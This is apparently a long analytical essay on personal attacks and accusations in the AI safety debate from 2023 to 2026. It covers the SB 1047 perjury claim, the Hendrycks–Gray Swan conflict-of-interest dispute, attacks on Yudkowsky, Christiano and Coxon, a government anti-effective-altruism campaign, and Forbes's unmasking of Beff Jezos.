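The claim that SB 1047 could send AI developers to jail came from a real clause. The version before the Assembly in early summer required developers to certify to the Frontier Model Division, "under penalty of perjury", that they were complying with the law. Perjury is a felony in California, and the state Senate's Appropriations Committee estimated that expanding the crime might cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration.

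To prove perjury under the standard that Brookings quotes, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant "willfully" stated that something was true while knowing it was false. A developer who certified that a model had passed its safety tests, knowing that nobody had run them, would have risked jail, but one who ran the tests, reported the results honestly and missed a danger would not.

Opponents described the clause with varying accuracy. The firm a16z warned in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new agency could go to jail for perjury. This is true of deliberate misrepresentation, although a reader could take it to cover honest mistakes. Ng made a more careful point in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He asked how a team could tell whether it had met a vague requirement before swearing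 that it had, and called this "a scary situation for developers". Ng was right to want clearer duties, but an honest judgment that turns out to be mistaken is not perjury.

In a June 2024 open letter, Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* reports that roughly 140 AI start-ups also signed. The letter was circulating by June 23, when Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted it.

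Brian Chau, an ally of the e/acc movement, may have made the same claim earlier. Chau writes the newsletter From the New World and was executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that campaigned against AI regulation. Its *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) as a board member. Chau wrote in his newsletter's *Block SB 1047* that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". He wrote this after the Senate vote of May 21 and probably before Y Combinator's letter, because he describes the bill's coverage without the $100 million minimum added in June. The two sentences are very similar, but both could exaggerate the same clause, and nothing shows that Y Combinator took its version from Chau.

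Y Combinator was connected to e/acc through its chief executive, Garry Tan, who had used the label. The founders who signed the letter were backing a powerful incubator's statement about a law they thought might hurt them, which does not make them accelerationists.

Less is documented about posts on X. Wiener complained about social media posts by Y Combinator and a16z but did not quote them. Brookings gives the most extreme version of the claim, that the new regulator could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research", but does not say who wrote it or where. It is unknown how many accounts repeated the claim, or how many of those were e/acc.

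Wiener answered on July 1 with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter to both firms. He called the jail claim "categorically false" and a "scare tactic". "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform. He added that the bill did not apply to start-ups. He asked both firms for detailed proposals to improve the bill and said neither had sent any.

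In August, legislators replaced the penalty of perjury with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Chau welcomed the change in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, but took it as an admission that the bill had previously meant "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", which he said Wiener had denied. Wiener was right to deny it, because the old clause punished false statements to the state, not publishing a model. Brookings expected the amendment to have little practical effect, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them.

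Some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against an unpopular company, and that worry remains reasonable after these corrections. Brookings treats whether the bill should have included criminal penalties as an open question. Y Combinator could fairly have argued along those lines, but it falsely told founders that they could go to jail for a failure of foresight.

The claim was a lie only if the people behind the letter knew it was false. Lovely's title accuses opponents of lying, and Wiener's phrase "scare tactic" comes close to doing so, but neither shows that Y Combinator understood the clause and misdescribed it on purpose. In October 2025, after the bill had failed, Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, recalled the claim as a rumour that venture capital firms had spread. Following the account AI safety groups gave him, he placed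 it in a longer history of Silicon Valley's attempts to intimidate its critics. The claim could have frightened founders, but its effect on the bill's supporters is harder to see. It attacked no supporter by name, though it made Wiener and the sponsors look like people who wanted to jail programmers.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Opponents of SB 1047 criticised Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, more personally than any other supporter. Hendrycks is an AI researcher who created several widely used tests of AI models and advises Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. He defended the bill in posts on X and testified for it before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on July 2, 2024. On July 16, Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sold AI safety and security tools, announced its public launch.

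By the next day, people on X were suggesting that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and he was answering them. On July 19, the online magazine Pirate Wires made the case in full in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024). Gorrell argued that CAIS's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name" and that the bill required outside audits of large AI models. He argued that Gray Swan's first two products, Shade and Cygnet, could sell well in the market those audits would create, and that Hendrycks could gain "enormous power" over AI if Gray Swan's tools became the industry standard.

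Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would work like accountants, checking whether a company had carried out the safety measures it promised but not judging whether its testing was good enough. He also said that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any effort to do so. Gorrell called these answers "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that an accounting firm would need test results to examine, and that Shade could supply them. He also noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as a co-founder and chief strategy adviser, and that a company with no plan to sell audits could still decide to do so later.

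On July 25, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) published a statement. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047, had not designed its products to meet the bill's audit requirements, and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company". It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

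It was fair to ask about the stake. Hendrycks was urging legislators to pass a law that would make the biggest AI companies take testing more seriously, and he partly owned Gray Swan, which sold testing tools. The company had not yet been announced when he testified, so the public could not easily have known about his stake. Gray Swan's statement responds well to the suggestion that it would become an auditor, but only partly to Gorrell's better point that developers might buy its tools to prepare for someone else's audit. Even if the tools are useful to every developer, they might sell better once the law requires the largest ones to test their models. Hendrycks's divestment addressed this concern more effectively than the company's denial.

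The article's claims about motive and influence were weaker. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that his group gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Gorrell quoted this but kept the phrase "in all but name". The article also needed a correction to its argument about power, because an early version said the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors. That would have let a friendly regulator send business to a favoured firm, but the bill gave the division no such role. Since developers would write their own safety plans, Gray Swan also had no obvious way to control the standards.

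Some supporters saw the affair as an attempt to discredit Hendrycks. Astral Codex Ten blamed "trolls" and praised him for giving away about $20 million in equity. According to a corrective footnote, the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he had turned down. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he took $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale AI, with no equity from Scale. Someone writing a bill to enrich himself would be unlikely to make these choices, but they don't make the original question unfair.

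Supporters of the bill raised the same kind of question about Li. Lovely complained that her Fortune article did not mention a16z's investment in her start-up, and Astral Codex Ten repeated the complaint after Newsom picked her to help design new AI rules. Li and Hendrycks both had real financial interests that were worth disclosing, but those interests do not show that either of them was insincere. If the question about Li was legitimate, so was the one about Hendrycks.

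The hostile posts are mostly missing from the published record. Pirate Wires refers to "suggestions", Astral Codex Ten to trolls and Goldman to critics, but none of them names an account or gives a count. The posts may therefore have been a pile-on or a few dozen sceptical replies, and there is no basis for attributing them to e/acc accounts. The signed article was an accusation about motives, not harassment. Its central question was fair, but it included a good deal of speculation.

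### Boycotts and pressure on other supporters

Anthropic's letter to Newsom in August prompted more attacks. An opponent of the bill called for a boycott of the company in a post that got more than 600,000 views. Tan warned that Anthropic's customers were paying attention to how "decelerationist" its policy staff made the company. In the round-up *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who supported the bill, called Tan's remark a threat and an attempt to silence dissent.

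Customers are entitled to drop a supplier over its politics, and Anthropic was large and had plenty of money to defend itself. But Tan ran an incubator full of start-ups that needed AI models, so a warning from him could matter to smaller firms that were thinking of backing the bill.

Chau responded in From the New World with *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, the clearest example in the SB 1047 fight of somebody close to e/acc discussing whom to target. He disliked the boycott post at first because it reminded him of "purity spirals", in which members of a group compete to punish the disloyal. But he agreed with Tan and listed what he called effective targets for boycotts or ostracism: Anthropic as a company, Wiener, Hendrycks, and the funder Open Philanthropy with its donor Dustin Moskovitz. He advised readers not to target anonymous accounts, people with no power, or people trying to stay out of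 politics, and he was very reluctant to target Anthropic's individual employees.

Chau was openly calling for named people to be excluded, although his main purpose was to make his own side more restrained. He proposed no date, wording or action, and there is no evidence that anyone acted on his list, so it is poor evidence of coordination. The list does suggest that hostility to Hendrycks had little to do with Gray Swan by then, because Hendrycks had agreed to sell his stake a month earlier and Chau listed him simply as an activist.

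When Elon Musk endorsed the bill on August 26, he predicted that it would "make some people upset". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, joked that Musk had left California and was now supporting a law to hurt it. According to Mowshowitz, Beff Jezos made the same argument. Mowshowitz replied that xAI was still in California. This is a documented case of an e/acc founder attacking a supporter of SB 1047, but Musk was the richest man in the debate and owned X, and he was accused only of having a selfish motive.

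Less prominent supporters were more cautious. Aidan McLaughlin, who founded the start-up Topology AI and posts as Aidan McLau, described himself as an accelerationist and a libertarian and said he was "coming out of the closet" as a supporter of the bill. He thought there was a "general stigma about supporting regulation as an ai founder", but said many of the opponents he had talked to were smart, patient and fair. Daniel Eth, another supporter, replied that he knew plenty of AI researchers who backed the bill quietly. Still, more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in favour of it.

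More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed a letter organised by Encode Justice. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball dismissed them as "literal actors" who knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Ball made the remark in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a piece in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, while urging the AI safety movement to work with people like him. The remark was condescending to the signatories, but he was criticising a political alliance and did not single anybody out.

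Opponents said much less about the sponsors' other staff. Chau called CAIS an "extremist organization" and warned of a regulator full of "unelected decels", and Tan dismissed a list of supporting groups with "EA just doing EA things", but these remarks were aimed at groups. Pirate Wires named Calvin because of what he had said on the podcast, and later added his clarification about the Action Fund's origins. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, told Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, but he was talking about opposition to the bill and did not mention abuse. Economic Security Project Action, which had no roots in effective altruism, attracted almost no personal criticism.

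None of these accounts describes a death threat or the exposure of private details in connection with SB 1047. Wiener had received death threats over earlier bills on other subjects, so he would have recognized one. The absence of such reports is more informative in Astral Codex Ten than in the newspapers, because the blog's sources were supporters who wanted to tell their side of the story and complained freely about trolls, lies and a biased poll. They had good reason to mention threats too, unless the targets wanted to keep them private.

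### Wiener's complaint and the opponents' answer

Wiener told Goldman in July, soon after his letter to the two firms, that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is." He compared it to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*. Goldman saw plenty of quarrelling and "snarky memes" on social media but thought the comparison made a serious dispute look like a fight over territory. In the same interview, Wiener called the legislative process "fairly collaborative" and praised some of the industry's lobbyists, so by "toxic" he evidently meant the atmosphere around the bill more than his own meetings about it.

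Opponents felt that the other side exaggerated too. Lovely names Ball as a good-faith critic, and Ball's objections to the bill were substantive, but Ball also wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Wiener and the "doomers" were both "unreliable narrators". He complained, fairly, that Wiener described the opposition as a few loud voices when it included hundreds of academics, most start-up founders and senior Democrats in Congress. But Ball also overstated his case by writing that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill. One of its three sponsors was a progressive group from outside the movement.

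Ball also attributed Wiener's position to money. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to California YIMBY, a housing group, by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grant is documented, but it is weak evidence about Wiener's views on AI, and he had campaigned for more housing since at least 2018. Astral Codex Ten, following The New York Times, gives a simpler explanation for the bill, which is that Wiener had been going to gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed AI.

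Chau had a more specific example of exaggeration. When the August amendments came out, CAIS advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division", and Chau objected that legislators had merely renamed it. Both descriptions were misleading. A Board of Frontier Models did replace the division, but Brookings describes it as a narrower body that would issue technical guidance and update the thresholds. CAIS presented a reduction as an elimination, which was a smaller distortion than the jail claim.

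After the veto, Andreessen thanked Newsom on X. Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* credited the people he considered instrumental in defeating the bill, including Casado, Tan, Li, Andreessen and Yann LeCun of Meta. Ng wrote that Casado had organised "significant community efforts" and that Tan had organised Y Combinator against the bill. The campaign was therefore planned, and its leaders worked openly. Two of them, Andreessen and Tan, had used the e/acc label, but Ng mentioned neither Verdon nor Chau. He described planning for lobbying, which is not evidence that anybody organised attacks on individuals.

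Some supporters responded to the defeat with statements that Astral Codex Ten called "maybe slightly threatening", warning the industry that socialists would write the next bill and that it would be harsher. Opponents held a "Veto Party", where the documentary-maker met many start-up founders who were worried about what the bill would have done to open-source AI.

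## Attacks on individual AI safety researchers, 2023 to 2026

AI safety researchers also came under attack over matters unrelated to OpenAI's board or California's bill. Three cases have enough evidence to examine: the attacks on Eliezer Yudkowsky after his March 2023 essay in TIME magazine, on Paul Christiano in early 2024 when he was about to join the US AI Safety Institute, and on Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The dispute over Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan falls between the last two. There are no archived posts or solid reports of a pile-on against a named campaigner for a pause in AI development.

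The surviving evidence does not show that an e/acc account started any of the three attacks. For 2023, this may only be because nobody saved the posts. By 2026, the best-known attackers were cabinet officials, billionaires and newsletter writers.

### Yudkowsky and the TIME essay

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and became the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. In the TIME essay, he asked governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to make clear that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large AI training runs.

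People could object to that proposal without misreading it. But the published record of how people mocked it that spring lacks dated posts, view counts and account names, so it doesn't show who began the mockery or how much of it came from e/acc. The movement's founders were active at the time and debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen that same month, but that debate does not count as an attack.

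Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, reprints the essay's nuclear passage and accuses Yudkowsky of advocating the risk of nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere on Earth. The accusation is fair about the risk of nuclear war but too broad about AI research, because the passage is about large training runs, and most AI research does not involve one.

Gyges also reproduces two posts by Sam Altman from February 3, 2023, almost two months before the essay. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting people interested in it, and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman may have meant this as sincere credit, but it was also a joke at the expense of Yudkowsky, who wanted AGI development stopped. Altman headed a leading laboratory and did not call himself e/acc, so executives were needling safety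 researchers in public well before 2026.

In September 2026, an X user asked why leading figures in AI rarely engage with Yudkowsky's arguments. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that Yudkowsky's circle was too deep in its "sex cult" and on its "high horse" to see that it had made itself hard to take seriously. Roon then called Yudkowsky himself "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and "a good man".

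Yudkowsky continued to speak publicly. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, published a best-selling book in 2025, and in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of their conversation about whether AI endangers humanity.

### Twenty hostile screenshots

A LessWrong post collects twenty screenshots of early tweets against AI safety. The user who gathered them thought many were badly reasoned and some purely personal, and believed that they circulated widely among people who build AI systems. When the post appeared, e/acc was new enough that some commenters were just hearing of it.

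Screenshots are good evidence that these tweets existed and were worded as shown, and they remain available after an author deletes the original. They can also refute a universal claim, such as that nobody ever answered AI safety arguments with insults.

The selected tweets cannot show how common the hostility was. If people posted 2,000 tweets about AI safety in one week, someone looking for twenty hostile ones could find them whether 40 or 1,400 of the tweets were hostile. Several commenters noticed this problem immediately. One pointed out that the tweets had been chosen because they were critical and on Twitter, and thought that if they were typical, AI safety had unusually good public relations. Another expected that a search would find similar tweets about Mother Teresa.

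Showing that AI developers were reading the tweets would also require other evidence, such as a survey of developers or a record of who reposted the tweets. Johnston's much larger collection from 2026 can show which lines of attack recur, but it has the same limitation.

The comments also contain an early argument about whether e/acc was coordinated. One reader suspected that a few people were running many sock-puppet accounts, because the movement seemed to have appeared too quickly to be genuine. Another had watched it grow on Twitter and thought it was organic, but admitted that others could not check this impression. Deleted accounts added to the suspicion. None of this is conclusive, since pseudonymous users delete accounts for many reasons and a movement can seem sudden to somebody who has just noticed it.

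### Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

As far as the record shows, Paul Christiano's critics were inside the government. Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), which housed the new AI Safety Institute.

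In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that his expected appointment had "sparked outrage among NIST employees". They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly chose him herself. At least two anonymous sources said that some staff members and scientists had threatened to resign.

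Two anonymous sources are not enough to establish that staff revolted, though they can show that somebody was angry. One reader asked whether the sources worked at NIST, and other coverage treated the staff's opposition as a rumour. The threat, if anyone made it, did not stop Christiano's appointment, which the Department of Commerce announced on April 17 along with four others.

There was a real question about Christiano's objectivity. An institute that tests AI models for danger needs people who will report reassuring results as readily as alarming ones, and he had publicly given a high estimate of the risk. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that the president's executive order had assigned the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Kaushik's comment addresses doubts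 about Christiano's competence better than doubts about his objectivity. Still, the staff reportedly objected to his associations, and a complaint about his research would have carried more weight.

Published reports of this episode do not mention e/acc accounts. Such accounts may have posted about it, but the story began with unnamed officials talking to a reporter, and there is no sign that a social media campaign prompted them. The attack consisted of an accusation of bias and a group label, and no report describes a pile-on, a threat or exposure of private details.

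The label "doomer" soon spread to the trade press. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) described one of the five in its headline as "an AI 'doomer'" and reported that he had once predicted a 50 per cent chance of doom. The headline used a favourite e/acc insult to introduce a new member of a government agency. The quotation marks suggest that the editors knew the word was loaded, but they chose it over his qualifications.

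### Coxon's resignation and the "psy op"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after about three years of research there and, before that, at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this claim was a publicity stunt.

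By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Several colleagues backed him. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Christiano, by then out of government, warned that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

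Accusations that all this had been staged came almost as fast. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) traces them to a thread by the researcher Parker Thayer, who saw Coxon's post as the start of a "sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company and the platform on which they were all posting, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long before. A psy op, or psychological operation, is a planned effort to manipulate what people believe.

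Thayer had some evidence. Accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had amplified Coxon's post in its first minutes, when X's algorithm is deciding how widely to show a post. Thayer also pointed to two funders of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had both invested in Anthropic. The post also appeared very close to the release of a radical AI bill.

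Each of these facts has an ordinary explanation. An AI safety researcher's first readers are likely to be other people who worry about AI safety, and they would want to share a dramatic resignation without anyone telling them to. The reader who suspected e/acc of using sock puppets made the same mistake about the other side, treating speed as a sign of a hidden organiser. Congress had also become busy enough with AI that a resignation in most months would have fallen near a bill on the subject.

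The supposed motive is also confused. Thayer alleged a plan to regulate AI out of existence, which would ruin an investor in Anthropic. Ough describes a common theory that the leading laboratories want regulation because it would burden smaller competitors, but that could explain support for a law that adds paperwork, not one that ends the industry.

In response to the suggestion that he was helping to inflate his former employer's value, Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This is good evidence against a simple financial motive, but it does not address the separate allegation that he had help with publicity.

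Ben Goertzel, a long-standing researcher on artificial general intelligence, made the more careful case for that allegation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before he worked at either company, and had chosen his moment with that group's support. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear of AI "seems heartfelt". If Goertzel is right, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became afraid of his own work is wrong, and journalists should correct it. But it would be strange to call Coxon deceptive for saying publicly what he had believed for years.

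On September 24, Pirate Wires, the magazine that had questioned Hendrycks's interests two years earlier, reported that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third party. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of the magazine's post on the conservative forum Free Republic. The post relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked another AI safety figure in advance for interviews timed to coincide with the announcement. If these claims are confirmed, they would be evidence of planning and would mean that Coxon had misled people about his helpers. They would not make the warning false, just as organising against SB 1047 did not mean that the bill's opponents were lying about it.

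Other critics were less interested in who was behind the post. The Daily Wire complained that news outlets had not mentioned that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about four months. The complaint was reasonable, although he had spent nearly three years at leading laboratories. Stauffer (2026) raised the suspicion as a question in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published on a conservative legal blog. The Bhutanese reported that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the post "sanctimonious doomer posting". Gary Marcus, who had defended Helen Toner in 2024, said that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. His remark was plain criticism, since it disputed the claim without attacking Coxon's character.

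Two men with government posts also responded. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that the post gathered everybody's fears into "one well-written tweet". The Pentagon was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, demanded a pause in Anthropic's planned share sale until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower". Sacks was putting pressure on the company, and his demand only makes sense if Coxon's claims might be true, whereas Musk's theory requires them to be false.

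None of the critics named here identified themselves as e/acc supporters in these remarks. Some e/acc accounts probably joined in, given the size of the audience, but there is no count of hostile replies or list of who sent them, so it is also unclear whether Coxon faced a pile-on at all. He had 150 million views, prominent allies and prominent enemies, and he kept giving interviews, including one to Fox News.

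### The essays about Berkeley

On September 16, eight days after the resignation, an engineer named Ian Duncan published a long essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), on his personal website. It begins with Coxon's post and then turns to the rationalists, an internet subculture that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and is socially centred in Berkeley. Duncan argues that the public cannot judge the warning without knowing the people who make it, because their "arguments, marriages, feuds, and sexual proclivities" run through the organisations that now ask for the public's trust.

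The essay travelled quickly. Two days later a Chinese technology site published a version of it, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), whose title translates the original.

Duncan's best argument is about oversight. In Huxiu's summary, Coxon may be sincere, but the people who assess AI laboratories and the people who work in them belong to the same small circle of friends, with no rules for conflicts of interest. The logical remedies are compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside supervision. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone should want these as much as anyone. Private relationships are relevant to this argument when, for example, an evaluator lives with an employee of the company being evaluated.

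The essay also reports complaints that some community members found it hard to refuse sexual or social demands without losing their friends and work. If the complaints are true, they deserve investigation for those members' sake, but they have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

Much of the other material relies on guilt by association. It moves quickly from Coxon to Harry Potter fan fiction, a ceremony about the end of the world, and a breakaway sect whose members Duncan connects with six deaths. Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues at two companies believe and how those companies behave. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the part about beliefs within days, and details about anyone's sex life have no bearing on their confirmations.

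In a newsletter essay of October 23, Gyges went much further than Duncan, claiming that the centre of AI safety is a sex cult and that everyone else in the field is "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. Gyges has good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced important people. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. But this influence doesn't show that the field is cover for a cult. The theory also doesn't plausibly account for people like Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable", or for the about 1,400 employees of AI companies who had signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

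Both essays are signed and address a community more than any single member, and Duncan says that numerous published sources document his claims, so the essays are very different from doxxing. They can still expose people who never sought attention. Readers who hear that a named organisation is full of lovers and former lovers will start guessing who they are, and a woman who works there as an accountant may have to put up with the guesses.

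There is no evidence that either author belongs to e/acc. Duncan is unlikely to, because he dislikes the technology industry's right wing, where e/acc has most of its powerful allies. He accuses the rationalists of harbouring race science and "an affection for autocracy", and he is alarmed by an anti-democratic blogger's influence on the vice president's office.

### From anonymous accounts to government accounts

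In 2023 the most visible attacks on AI safety under an e/acc banner came from a few pseudonymous founders and Marc Andreessen. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) described the event at which President Trump signed his AI plan as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", and said that Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led them in Washington. "Accelerationists" was the reporter's word, and wanting AI to develop quickly does not make Sacks a member of e/acc. But he shared the movement's main goal and worked in the government.

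That November, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a month after he and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had publicly questioned the motives of AI safety groups. Fortune (2025) summarised this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires connected to effective altruism. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation and traced much of their money to a small group of donors. The funding is real and worth reporting, but it does not follow that the donors created the distrust. People can worry about their jobs and privacy without reading anything a think tank publishes.

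The largest burst came the week after Coxon's post. On September 14, 2026, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". On September 16, an image appeared of Trump with a raised fist, laid over the Pentagon. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) quotes its caption as saying that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

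The evidence of planning is better here than for any of the attacks on individuals. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) presents the posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026), the philosopher who helped to launch effective altruism, mentions an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", a dig at its concern for animals. He replies that the movement's donations to effective charities should save hundreds of thousands of lives. Some of the posts that seemed to come from different people may have come from a single office, since the department's posts came from an account named @DoWCTO and Michael was the department's chief technology officer.

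The campaign targeted a movement, so by itself it was neither a pile-on nor harassment of a researcher. But the Pentagon, unlike Beff Jezos, could take government work away from a researcher's employer. It had been using Anthropic for classified AI work, and Michael had said the week before that it had already moved about 90 per cent of that work away from the company. An Anthropic researcher who read that effective altruism was un-American could reasonably connect that claim with the loss of the work.

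In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) thinks the campaign may have backfired, since hostility to AI seemed to grow after it started. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Coxon's post was still spreading at the time, and one poll cannot separate its influence from the government's.

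The main thing officials took from e/acc was its choice of enemy. The founders had argued from thermodynamics and evolution that nobody should slow technology down. The administration said it was worried that China would win the AI race, and Forlini also cites a fear that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Other posts attacked effective altruism over some members' support for open borders, which is unrelated to AI. Officials may not even have taken the word "doomer" from e/acc, because it was internet slang before e/acc existed. "Decel" is much closer to the movement's own word, but it does not appear in the remarks by Trump, Michael, Sacks and Musk that reporters quoted that month.

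The insult "cult" has spread most widely. Andreessen used it in 2023 against people who wanted AI regulated, and Gyges used it in 2026 against Yudkowsky's circle. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, called the AI industry's own belief in a coming superintelligence cult-like. Peter Thiel, a billionaire who gave money to the rationalists for years, counts Yudkowsky among the legions of the Antichrist, according to Huxiu.

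Press coverage probably exaggerates how completely the attackers changed, because reporters cover a president's remark but might not cover a hundred anonymous accounts mocking Coxon for a week. The evidence supports only the conclusion that self-described e/acc accounts no longer lead the attacks that most people hear about.

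## Harassment from and against other groups, for comparison

The clearest case of someone losing their anonymity in the dispute over AI is that of Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc. On December 1, 2023, Forbes reported, against his wishes, that he ran the pseudonymous account Beff Jezos. Two weeks earlier, during the OpenAI crisis, he had been attacking others himself. His exposure is much better documented than the attacks on AI safety researchers, as are the death threats that Scott Wiener received between 2020 and 2022, before he introduced SB 1047.

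### How Forbes identified Beff Jezos

Verdon gave his fullest account of the investigation four weeks later, in the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. The reporters compared his voice in past talks with that of Beff Jezos in X's live audio rooms. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver analysed the voices and supported the match. Verdon says the reporters also looked at Securities and Exchange Commission filings and his private Facebook account. One reporter still lacked part of the story on the Thursday, but Verdon says Forbes staff then pooled their notes and had "way too much".

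The reporters also contacted his investors, who warned him that the article was coming. This frightened him because investors are the closest thing a start-up founder has to bosses. He tried to pre-empt the article by disclosing his company and some of its leaders, and he admitted that he was Beff Jezos because "they had me cornered at that point".

Mike Solana, who runs the magazine Pirate Wires, attacked Forbes the next day in *Thot Police*, arguing that Forbes would have had "very little to report" if Verdon had refused to talk. Verdon's account suggests otherwise, because his investors told him that the reporters had already "figured out everything". The interview improved the Forbes article but didn't reveal Verdon's identity. It also didn't amount to consent, since by then he could no longer keep his name out of the story.

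### The public-interest defence

Emily Baker-White, who wrote the article, agreed with her editors that naming Verdon was in the "public interest", according to emails that Solana says he reviewed. Verdon heard the same phrase from Forbes and connected it with his account, which had just reached 50,000 followers.

Political influence is a better reason to name the person behind an anonymous account than follower count, which is a poor reason by itself. Writing about earlier cases, the New Statesman (2022) accepted that publishing a name could technically count as doxxing, but argued that finding out who runs a politically influential account, or a potentially lucrative business, is also known as "reporting". One of its examples was a BuzzFeed News reporter's naming of the founders of Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital art. The Reuters journalists who unmasked the street artist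 Banksy argued that people who try to shape political debate should expect scrutiny. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, is more cautious in its discussion of that case and points out that the public has no right to know something just because it wants to.

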